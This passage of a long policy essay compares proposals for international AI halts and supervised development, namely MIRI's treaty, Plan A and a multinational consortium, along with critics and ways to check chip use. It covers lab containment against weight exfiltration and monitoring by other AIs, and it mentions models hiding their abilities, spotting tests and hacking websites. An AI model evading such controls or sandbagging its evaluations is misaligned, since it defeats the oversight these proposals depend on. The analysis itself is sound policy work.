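- governments could abuse their new powers over chips and researchers
- the United States would give up its lead
- inspections could leak military and commercial secrets
- companies and investors would lose money.

They think a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify all of this. They also argue that the agreement carries less risk of tyranny than the present course, which might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison matters only if someone can build an obedient superintelligence, which the authors doubt. Their case therefore depends mostly on the risk of extinction. A reader who puts that risk at one in ten thousand will probably think it too small to justify the agreement.

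They believed in 2025 that the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but saw no political will to do so. Delay could ruin the plan. Chips could spread too widely to track, and a government expecting inspectors in a year could use that time to build a secret datacentre. Developers might also learn to train powerful models on small, scattered clusters, or find an approach that needs far fewer chips.

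The most serious failure would be if someone trained a model that is dangerous merely to run. Barnett counts a model as dangerous in this way if it can do enough AI research to help build a more dangerous one. Barnett explains that a developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and no government could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to control what people run as well as what they train, even on clusters below the 16-chip limit.

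In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable of doing AI research. That judgement now looks out of date. By September 2026 Amodei was citing AI's contribution to its own development as a reason to slow down, and Scher now expects AI to be doing a substantial share of the research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A government that adopted the 2025 draft today would leave companies free to run existing models in declared facilities. To keep the halt effective, it would probably have to stop companies from using those models for AI research. Scher and colleagues say that such controls on inference would be more invasive than the ones they drafted.

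## Agreements that allow slower, supervised development

Governments could also use control over chips to slow AI development without stopping it, or to make rival countries develop AI where they can observe each other's work. Proposals range from exchanging information to giving one joint laboratory a worldwide monopoly.

### Declaring large training runs

Under the mildest arrangement, the United States and China would only notify each other of large training runs. Neither would have to delay a run, ask permission or admit inspectors. MIRI includes such notices as an early step towards the halt it proposes, but the two governments could adopt them alone. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar agreement about long-range ballistic missiles in 1988. Each promised at least 24 hours' notice of a launch, so that the other would not mistake a test for an attack.

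An agreement could require the two countries to declare every training run above 10^26 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100s takes 23 days to complete a run of that size, so a notice sent at the start would give the other government about three weeks' warning before the model existed. A government that had overestimated its rival might feel less need to hurry, but one that learned of a run ten times larger than any before it might hurry more.

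Declarations would also miss experiments and any post-training too small to cross the threshold. Missile launches were easier to verify because each side could watch the other's with its own radar and satellites. From outside, a datacentre training a model looks much like one serving customers, so a false declaration would be hard to expose without inspectors.

### Amodei's third step

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development starts with embedded evaluators and continues with coordination between companies in democratic countries. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance. He says the steps need not come in strict order and that some may be much harder than others.

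Export controls would stay in place, so China would have to slow down while still unable to buy the best American chips. This protects the American lead but is a poor offer to China, which would be agreeing to stay behind.

In September 2026, Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet. Arms treaties usually take years to negotiate, so his first two steps would have to deal with that danger without the third.

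Amodei does not want a halt, partly because he thinks researchers need capable models to study. He says a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compares studying alignment in those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

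### Plan A

The most detailed plan for supervised development is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A. It is a year-by-year story in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and superintelligence arrives in 2040. In the story, AI research would have been fully automated by 2030 without the deal. The group thinks an AI race without such a deal would probably end in human extinction or leave a tiny number of people in control of the world.

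The scenario recommends a course of action that its authors do not expect governments to follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group and used to work at OpenAI, told Lawfare that the scenario assumes the American government takes its advice. It does not assume this of other countries, which act in their own interests and cheat when they would benefit, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Alexander, a blogger, wrote a little of the plan but speaks only for himself.

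#### Chips and datacentres

The two countries would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, find the existing ones and move nearly all of them into licensed datacentres, called "whitesites", that both could audit. Most chips are already in datacentres too big to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. Alexander reports that the group expects to find 98.5 per cent of them. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise an interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the extra cost of each new datacentre at 0.1 to 1 per cent.

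*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a later post on Alexander's blog, lists the main rules:

- chip factories, large buyers and datacentres register with their government and accept inspections
- anyone who resells chips needs permission
- datacentres protect themselves well against cyberattacks
- datacentres that train AI publish basic facts, such as the size of each run, and can prove which code they are running
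- the chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China stop them at any time.

The last rule is part of an arrangement called "mutually assured compute destruction". Each power could disable the other's AI chips, so neither should expect to gain by breaking the deal and racing ahead. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would check that it did, with no world regulator above them.

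#### Public research

Plan A would make all AI research public, whereas MIRI's treaty would forbid people to publish much of it. The openness is meant to let every government see what the leading companies are doing, and to help dozens of companies around the world catch up so that no single one can dominate. *total research transparency would be nice*, a commentary on the plan, calls this openness the main way the parties would decide what to regulate. If a Chinese company published a method that made its models better at deceiving their testers, American researchers could spot the problem and ask for a rule against it.

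A drawback of openness is that people working on a secret project could read everything too. Openness would also be expensive for Anthropic and OpenAI, because their methods are very valuable to them while competitors lack them.

#### The schedule

The dates below mostly follow the summary in ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略*.

| Period | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
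| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal. Companies stop developing new models but keep running existing ones. |
| 2030 | Most of the world's countries have joined a consortium that manages AI development. |
| 2030–2035 | Companies train better models under a ceiling on capabilities, which rises in steps to the level of top human experts. |
| 2035 | AI and robots do about 85 per cent of all work, and the economy roughly doubles every year. |
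| 2035–2039 | The ceiling stays where it is while researchers work on alignment. |
| 2040 | Governments relax the limits, and AI advances to superintelligence. |

Both countries would raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount. Countries outside the original deal would get datacentres, access to the models and a share of the wealth, but no real vote.

This pace is slow only compared with an uncontrolled race. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo says in Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. Under the plan, the American government would pay each citizen a dividend from AI income, starting at $25,000 a year in 2033 and passing $1 million by 2035. Growth that fast could upset the deal. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would grow by a factor of (2.5 ÷ 2)^10, or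 about nine, in ten years. The plan therefore confines the fastest growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

#### Why the pause comes at the level of top experts

The plan is to use AI that is clever enough to do most of the alignment research but not clever enough to escape. In Alexander's description, guards search people for USB drives, AIs from other companies and countries watch every action, and human monitors look into anything suspicious. The datacentre's connection to the outside is so slow that a model would need decades to send out a copy of its weights. These safeguards are meant to work even if the AIs are not well aligned, but researchers would need to make the AIs trustworthy before relying on what they say about alignment.

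The slow connection is hard to arrange. A datacentre would have to limit its outgoing traffic to about 13 kilobits a second, slower than an old telephone modem, to ensure that copying out a one-terabyte model took at least 20 years. The limit could be higher for larger models, but a datacentre with millions of customers would need some other way to tell ordinary answers from smuggled weights.

Alexander says the genius-level AIs would have about ten years for this work, although the published schedule leaves only about five at the final ceiling. Once people are very confident the AIs are aligned, governments would give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, so that no human leader could start a war or seize power. Elected and party leaders would keep control of ordinary policy. Many people who like the rest of the plan will probably oppose giving AIs this authority.

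### How much hidden computing would matter

If inspectors found 98.5 per cent of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, they would miss about 300,000, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about eight days. There will be far more chips by 2029.

Rodriguez and Cox calculate that a government which secretly used its hidden chips to build a military AI could not keep up with the legal projects. It would still need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion (AI improving itself very quickly) and gain a decisive advantage. The legal projects would start with about 65 times as many chips and would also get the new ones. If the monitored stock doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1.5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent in five years.

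This leaves very little margin. The deal runs for eleven years, from 2029 to 2040, and for most of the last five years, legal projects stay at the ceiling while a secret one could continue. The secret project could save years of work by reading the published research. Having more chips than a cheat mainly protects a country against a weapon the cheat controls. But if the secret project built a superintelligence and lost control of it, everyone, including the cheat, would be in danger.

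### Why its authors would not simply stop

The AI Futures Project sketches a halt as Plan S, and in its discussion of the plan on the forum LessWrong, one author says that Plan S might even be better than Plan A. The main reason for preferring Plan A is that agreements break down. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades before lapsing in 2026, and that the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If a halt collapsed after 20 years in which nobody had learned how to align a superintelligence, the race would start again from the same place.

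The authors' own figures show how serious this problem is. They estimate a 48 per cent chance that their deal would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years, according to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the risk is the same every year, then

chance of lasting *t* years = 0.52^(*t* ÷ 10)

which gives 49 per cent for Plan A's eleven years and 14 per cent for the thirty that Yudkowsky thought alignment might take. A halt might have a different risk. It would deny governments an enormous amount of wealth, which gives them a reason to leave, but it would also spare them the upheavals of Plan A's economy.

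Alexander gives other reasons for not going slower. Hidden chips become more dangerous the longer a secret project can use them. Better chips and algorithms will eventually put dangerous training beyond inspectors' reach, and preventing that could take authoritarian measures. A long delay would also leave people without AI's help against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers.

Supporters of a halt have answered several of these points. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little. She also doubts that people would forget to restart something so valuable, and compares this worry to a man on fire refusing to be put out in case he can never get warm again. This is a good answer to the fear that a halt would last forever, but Plan A is mostly concerned that it would end too soon.

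A commenter in the LessWrong discussion objected that Plan A lets research continue, so someone might discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware, and everybody would read about it. The commenter would restrict what researchers can publish, as the United States has done with military radar, and would station Chinese and American officials in each other's laboratories. One of the plan's authors replied that it already includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The author added that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if the political will appeared.

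Another participant asked what would happen if the two governments found such an algorithm in secret. Each could run it without the other noticing, so the deal could not be enforced. The commenter conceded that this would still be very bad news and put the chance of extinction within three years at 95 per cent, but thought any delay before then was worth having. Secrecy would therefore be a way to gain time, and the question under Plan A would be what people do with it.

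A supporter of a longer halt suggested raising human intelligence, perhaps by three standard deviations across the whole population, and leaving the hard decisions to the wiser people this would produce. One Plan A author thought this almost impossible in less than 30 years and unlikely even in 60. Cleverer people might also race towards superintelligence faster. The two sides disagree most about how hard alignment is. If AIs at the level of top experts can solve it in a few years, a halt wastes time. The supporter compared people's understanding of alignment today to the ancient Greeks' understanding of Moon landings, and if that is right, five years of AI-assisted research may achieve very little.

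### A version with far fewer chips

Plan A lets the number of chips grow quickly and limits progress in algorithms. A variant called Plan A* would instead severely restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms keep improving, though more slowly because researchers would have less hardware for experiments. The commenter who proposed it thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. In its most drastic form, the United States, its allies and China would dismantle the factories that make AI chips and destroy many of the existing chips.

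If Plan A broke down in 2036, both countries would have huge numbers of chips and AIs as capable as the best human experts, so they could race much faster than today. Dismantling the chip supply chain beforehand would slow them down, because they would first have to rebuild factories that took specialised companies in several countries decades to develop.

The gain of 15 to 30 years depends on scarce chips greatly slowing research. Suppose the computation needed for a given capability kept falling to a third of its previous level each year, as MIRI estimates it has been. Destroying nine-tenths of the chips would then gain only about two years (log 10 ÷ log 3 = 2.1), and gaining 15 years would require cutting the number of chips by a factor of 3^15, or about 14 million. Another commenter guesses that about 90 per cent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, which would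 make a gain of 15 to 30 years more plausible.

Dismantling the supply chain would also be far more expensive for the public. The factories that make AI chips make chips for phones and PCs too, and people would lose Plan A's dividend and the growth that pays for it.

### What governments can see and what they will accept

Friedman mainly criticises Plan A for confusing what inspectors could observe with what governments would agree to. Inspectors may be able to count nearly every chip, but governments must still let them in, share their research and give a rival the power to switch off their datacentres. He argues that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on. He notes that individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening. Combined with the 48 per cent risk of breakdown, this implies a roughly 2 to 8 per cent chance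 that governments adopt it and keep it in good order for ten years.

*Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) answers that vaguer plans may have just as many problems, which nobody has noticed because nobody has written those plans out in such detail, and it asks other people to write competing scenarios. This is a fair reply to a critic with a rival plan, but it does not make the plan any more likely. *Plan A* has a better argument about China, which in its scenario is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Amodei's third step offers China nothing comparable. The tie would be much harder to sell in Washington, because the United States would be giving up its lead.

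A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's launch post suggests that an American president might just take over AI companies if the public came to fear them, a possibility the scenario leaves out. The reader thinks a takeover would be simpler to explain to voters than a deal with China, and doubts that any government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands.

Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* lists the most common objections to the plan, several of which contradict one another. Some people call it far too slow and others still too fast. Another common objection is that controlling chips leads to dictatorship. The post on Alexander's blog replies that the United States already regulates drugs such as Xanax in much the same way, with registered factories, inspected pharmacies and a database of sales, and a month's supply still costs about $14. The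 comparison works well for the paperwork, but drug regulation has no equivalent of the plan's switch, which would let the Chinese government shut down datacentres.

#### Judgement and conduct

Even with perfect information about chips and code, officials must decide when a model is safe enough to raise the ceiling, and that decision depends partly on their character. Suppose a test suggests that a new model may be hiding its abilities, and the official reading the result knows that a higher ceiling would double the economy. He might honestly convince himself that the test was faulty. Inspectors would not detect this, because no chip would be missing and no record would be false.

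Supporters can reply that the deal does not need virtuous officials, because a country that cheats loses its chips. That threat should deter deliberate breaches, but it does not prevent wishful thinking, especially when both governments want the same convenient answer. Publishing the research helps somewhat, because outside scientists could see the test result and object, though a government would still have to be willing to listen.

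### A single international project

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose ending the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, by permitting only one institution to develop advanced AI. Member states would fund this consortium together, share its benefits fairly and forbid everyone else to do such work, though companies could keep building narrow systems for particular tasks. The proposal deliberately leaves aside whether governments would agree and which laws would enforce the ban. Miotti's proposed treaty of the same year, with its cap of 10^24 FLOP, would provide much of that ban.

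A monopoly has advantages for safety. If the consortium's researchers found something alarming, they could stop for a year without falling behind a competitor. Governments would also have only one set of models to protect from theft, and good security is easier to afford at one site than at dozens.

But a joint project needs nearly all the policing that a halt needs. Inspectors would have to find hidden chips and stop unauthorised training everywhere else, and governments would also have to agree on who ran the laboratory. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent than CERN, the European centre for particle physics, to which people often compare such projects. CERN's members never asked other countries to give up their own accelerators. Under the Baruch Plan, the United States proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work, and offered to give up its bombs once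 the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to give up its bombs first, and the plan failed. The United States and China could quarrel in the same way over who hands over their chips and best models first.

The consortium would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled its council or its computers would control the only advanced AI in the world, and no independent laboratory could check its work or use a different model to monitor the consortium's. Plan A avoids this by spreading frontier development across dozens of companies, but that leaves many more places to guard. The consortium's monopoly also might not last. A country that left would take home scientists who had worked on the most advanced models, and it could start a rival project if it had kept some chips hidden.

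## The case against international control

People oppose international control of AI chips for reasons that often conflict. Some doubt that superintelligence is coming soon, while others want it quickly because it might cure ageing. An argument against a thirty-year halt may not apply to a smaller agreement.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case against such controls in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to spread through the economy slowly, with people still making the important decisions. They want governments to invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, and they reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can get powerful AI.

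Their example is phishing, or fraud by email. A model cannot distinguish a persuasive message meant for an advertisement from one meant for a scam, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or fail to stop criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Similarly, screening orders for synthetic DNA would help even against terrorists who had never used AI. Defenders also need capable models to find security flaws in their software before attackers do.

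Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophic loss of control speculative, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Similarly, astronomers in early 2025 put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth at about 2 per cent, and later measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody would give an AI much power until it had done well in less important jobs, where a system that took orders too literally would fail. They also expect most of the harm from accidents to be local, as with nuclear power. If it is, Yudkowsky's main reason for a worldwide law no longer holds.

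Their later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that restrictions would gain a few months at most, because anyone can soon download models nearly as good as the best closed ones. A government that wanted more time would have to restrict those models, then remote access to other models, and perhaps research. If somebody then found a much cheaper way to train models, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences. They also say that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium. That is hard to reconcile with a supply chain in which one company makes every EUV machine, although the amount of hardware needed for any given capability keeps falling.

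Scher and colleagues reply that attack sometimes takes far fewer resources than defence, as may be the case with biological weapons. Even where defenders eventually win, there could be a period when AI can break into important systems that nobody has yet secured. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk, and complain that governments have done too little about it.

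Some events in 2026 count against other parts of their case. The sites that OpenAI's agents hacked included an Australian government portal, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*, so the accident crossed borders. A model that can often tell when someone is testing it, as Astra can, might also behave well in minor jobs and badly in important ones. But the companies found out what their agents had done and responded with pauses and closer monitoring, which is roughly how people learn to manage a normal technology.

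The AI Futures Project thinks the main disagreement is about speed. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within two to ten years, and will then become so capable that arguments about what it cannot do no longer apply. Narayanan and Kapoor's August 2026 essay, "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", presents early evidence from two case studies, according to their index of essays, *At a glance*. Two cases are thin evidence about what models will be able to do in 2028. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, who believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

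This is mostly a dispute about facts, and the next few years of AI research should do a lot to settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nearly every limit on who may build powerful AI, including those in all the treaties described above. But they call export controls on chips a "modest intervention", and they support incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and more international cooperation. They could probably accept an agreement that only required countries to declare large training runs. Most of the defences they want would also be useful under a treaty. The main exception is the free release of powerful models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

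### The cost of waiting

A halt would also delay whatever good superintelligence might do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares humanity to a heart patient considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during the operation, but is certain to die without treatment. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

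Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live. If medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching superintelligence carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once. It still lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

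This compares launching now with never launching. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, waiting is often worthwhile, but usually for less than ten years. He would move quickly until a superintelligent system is nearly ready, then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn most about safety when they have the real system to test. He adds that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch, since they have less to lose and may not live to see a later one.

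He argues against a halt lasting decades. He can imagine the United States and China agreeing to suspend large training runs for a limited time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI datacentres are idle. He also says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

People who want to slow AI down without stopping it can answer that little would be lost. In a post reproduced in Zvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the employees' letter, says the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. MIRI cannot give the same answer for the halt it proposes, although it would let people keep existing models and would exempt safe medical AI.

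In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström finds Bostrom's position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries about posterity, but he also fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that the calculation assumes away nearly all the moral problems. Ordinary people want their children to live and the world to go on after them, and a count of their own remaining years leaves that out. Bostrom replied that he would defend this way of counting only as one part of a sensible ethical view.

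### How much risk would justify a halt

Bostrom's figure for daily deaths gives a simple way to see where the choice turns. It comes to 62 million deaths a year, or 0.78 per cent of eight billion people. Assume that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths from its first day, which is generous to the case for speed. Assume also that a halt of *t* years would remove the whole risk of extinction, *p*, which is generous to the halt. Launching now saves a fraction 1 − *p* of the people alive today, and waiting saves 1 − 0.0078*t*. The halt therefore saves more lives if

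*p* > 0.0078 × *t*

The table shows how large the risk must be for a halt to be worthwhile. The second row is for a halt that removes only half of the risk. In the last row, future generations have nine times the weight of everyone alive today, a number chosen only for illustration.

| | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt removes all risk, only people alive today count | 0.8% | 7.8% | 23% |
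| Halt removes half the risk, only people alive today count | 1.5% | 14% | 38% |
| Halt removes all risk, future generations count too | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.3% |

Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify a halt that could last decades. If only people alive today count, that risk justifies a perfectly effective halt of about 13 years, but not 30. If future generations also count, it easily justifies 30 years. So two people who agree that the risk is 10 per cent can still disagree about the treaty because they value different things. Somebody who puts the risk at one in ten thousand will reject even a one-year halt under all of these assumptions, and would have to raise that estimate to support one.

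Waiting to build superintelligence has a downside even for people who care mostly about future generations, because something else might destroy humanity in the meantime. If nuclear war, engineered viruses and other dangers carried a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, and superintelligence would have removed that chance, waiting thirty years would add about 3 percentage points of risk. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs such dangers against the risk from AI and finds that accepting a few per cent of AI risk could easily be rational for humanity.

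Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on estimates of the risk from AI. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject.

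Critics are right that a precise estimate of the risk would be worthless. But a government that declines to act is also making an assumption about the risk, and the table at least shows what that assumption is. A minister who thinks the risk is between 5 and 50 per cent does not need a better estimate to decide on a one-year halt, though she would need one to decide on a thirty-year halt if she counted only people alive today.

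### Power over the world's chips

Another objection is that nobody could be trusted to run the halt. Under MIRI's treaty, two governments would decide how nearly all the world's advanced chips could be used, and their officials would question scientists about their work. Bostrom worries that enforcing a worldwide ban could push the world towards totalitarianism. He also fears that a temporary ban would become permanent. Most of the people in charge would be neither very old nor very sick, so they could always find a reason to wait a little longer, and no other country would be free to go ahead.

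Governments have overreached before when a new technology frightened them. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to post bomb-making information on the internet, as Narayanan and Kapoor recall in their 2026 essay. The American government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Congress passed a much narrower version of the bill, and court rulings and executive action eventually undid the encryption rules. An international council would need equivalent checks, which are harder to build when its members are the world's most powerful governments.

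To guard against abuse, Scher and colleagues suggest defining officials' powers narrowly, having several countries share control and making the process transparent. They also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Those precedents show that a government can run such a system, but they do little to reassure people who fear it.

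The risk of abuse depends largely on whether the controllers could use the chips themselves or only stop others from using them. Under MIRI's proposal, owners would keep their chips, so corrupt inspectors could block a rival's work or steal its secrets, but they would have to seize datacentres before they could build anything themselves. The consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis propose would run the world's only advanced AI laboratory, which would make it much more valuable to capture. A simple register of large clusters would give officials far less power than either. Interviews with scientists and other checks on their work are needed mainly to enforce the research ban, so a treaty without that ban could drop most of them.

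The objection is therefore strongest against particular institutions. Bostrom even thinks a well-verified international ban might avoid one danger of national bans, which is that they may exempt the armed forces and so move AI development into secret military projects. People who agree on all this may still disagree about whether a small chance of extinction is worse than a larger chance of tyranny.

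### Countries and companies that are behind

Rules adopted now could also keep today's AI leaders ahead. Amodei's September plan would slow everyone down while keeping China from buying the best chips. China called the American proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, as writing that the proposals were meant to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology" and shut China out of AI governance.

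The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but it describes the effect of Amodei's plan fairly. It objects to American terms, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, has himself called for laws, monitoring and early-warning systems to keep AI under human control. Plan A would give China an equal position and MIRI's plan would give it a veto, so the objection doesn't fully apply to either. China might still reject both.

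Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, makes a similar complaint about companies. He supports independent evaluations but opposes limits that the leading AI companies negotiate among themselves. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). His objection fits MIRI's halt poorly, because the halt would ban the models that Anthropic and OpenAI hope to sell next. It applies better to a licence that only a rich company could afford.

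Countries with little computing power have more reason to object. MIRI's council would start with two members. Scher and colleagues expect other states to join once they understand the danger. They would offer reluctant states security and access to AI infrastructure, and threaten them with sanctions if necessary. At the prices quoted earlier, a thousand H100s cost about $30 million and could pass MIRI's upper limit in 23 days, so the treaty would forbid training runs that many middle-income countries could afford. Those countries would then depend on models that American and Chinese companies had trained before the halt. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, countries with short life expectancies would also lose the most from waiting.

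But a country with few chips still faces the danger if it stays outside a treaty, and it has no control over the companies creating that danger. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" in November 2026 and said it was past time for international frameworks. A fairer treaty might give such countries votes, guaranteed access to computing and a share of the income from AI. These changes to the terms would be compatible with any of the limits on training.

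### The American lead

The Trump administration's objection is much broader. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence. He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that people must manage carefully. After a summit with Xi in September, he had argued that the United States was ahead "by a lot" and that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). Even so, he agreed with Xi on a channel for urgent communication about AI incidents.

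Sacks opposes even domestic controls. He compares a federal body that tests models before release to the DMV, the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicts that "China's gonna win" if Congress creates such a body, and expects the big companies to capture it. Freedom Bunker's admiring article *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) collects these remarks. Sacks also told CBS News that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Yet his biggest worry is that a company will train a superintelligence to think of itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions. Yudkowsky has a fairly similar fear, but he thinks nobody knows how to train models safely, whereas Sacks blames how Anthropic trains its models.

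Someone can also take the danger seriously and still want to develop AI faster. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI but agrees with much of their policy. It argues that if AI is going to be that powerful, the West must keep control of it and must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

This is a good argument against the United States slowing down alone, but a weaker one against a treaty that also binds China, because the United States would not then fall behind while it waited. MIRI's halt would stop both countries roughly where they are. American companies would still own most of the chips and the best existing models, but would lose the chance to make that lead decisive. The United States would give up more under Plan A, which deliberately lets China catch up. Either treaty would fail if China cheated successfully, but whether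 it could is a separate question.

Lifland replies that the United States' lead is too short to justify the downsides of protecting it. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, and that the United States is not nearly that far ahead. He would pause AI research now, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race whatever happened, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race.

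Trump and Lifland disagree about facts, mainly how hard alignment is, and about which outcome to fear most. Winning the race could be worth a great deal if American companies can learn to control a superintelligence in the months before rivals catch up, but otherwise the United States would only be the first country to lose control of one.

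## Checking what declared chips are used for

A government could cheat on one of these treaties by hiding chips, or by declaring them and then using them for forbidden work. Since training and serving customers look similar from outside, inspectors would need records of what the chips did and a way to test whether they are true.

Several of the main ideas come from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Under its proposal, each AI chip would occasionally save a copy of the model weights held in its memory. The company would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data and settings, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a chip's saved weights matched no declared run, the inspectors would have evidence of an undeclared one.

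Baker and colleagues separate three questions that inspectors need to answer: whether the declared work ran as described, whether it obeyed the rules, and whether the facility did anything else. The third is the hardest to rule out, since the company has to prove that something did not happen.

### One training run, step by step

Suppose a company has 10,000 H100s in a declared facility. It wants to use 1,000 of them for a training run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, which MIRI's treaty would allow with approval, and the other 9,000 to serve customers. The run takes about 12 days if each chip manages 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second. If the company secretly trained a model on the other 9,000 chips, it would pass MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 FLOP in about two and a half days. A check might go like this:

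1. The company declares the run. It submits the code, data and settings, and fixes random choices in advance, such as the order of the data.
2. During training, the company regularly saves the state of the model and gives the inspectors a hash of each saved file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from it, but if the company later changed a single digit, the fingerprint would no longer match.
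3. The inspectors' own meters record power use and network traffic, so that they can compare the activity of all 10,000 chips with the declaration.
4. The inspectors pick short segments of the run at random.
5. The company sends the files for those segments to a small datacentre that both governments trust, and machines there repeat the work.
6. The inspectors compare the results with the ones in the company's log.

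The inspectors must keep their choice of segments secret until they have the hashes. Otherwise the company could log those segments honestly and falsify the rest. If the results match, the inspectors can count the operations in the declared code, check its techniques against the approved list and test the finished model. They can check the 9,000 chips that serve customers in much the same way, by rerunning a sample of the answers.

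Hashes show that nobody has altered the log, but the log might be incomplete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a datacentre and the outside world and hash everything that passed through. A company could still train a model in secret, but it could not send the model out over those cables without leaving a record. Guards or cameras would also be needed to stop people from carrying data out of the building. Glass splitters would give the company its own copy of the signal going to the inspectors, so it could confirm that they received only hashes. The device is still only a design, and Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months.

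### How many segments to check

If a fraction *p* of the logged segments is false, and inspectors check *k* of them at random, then

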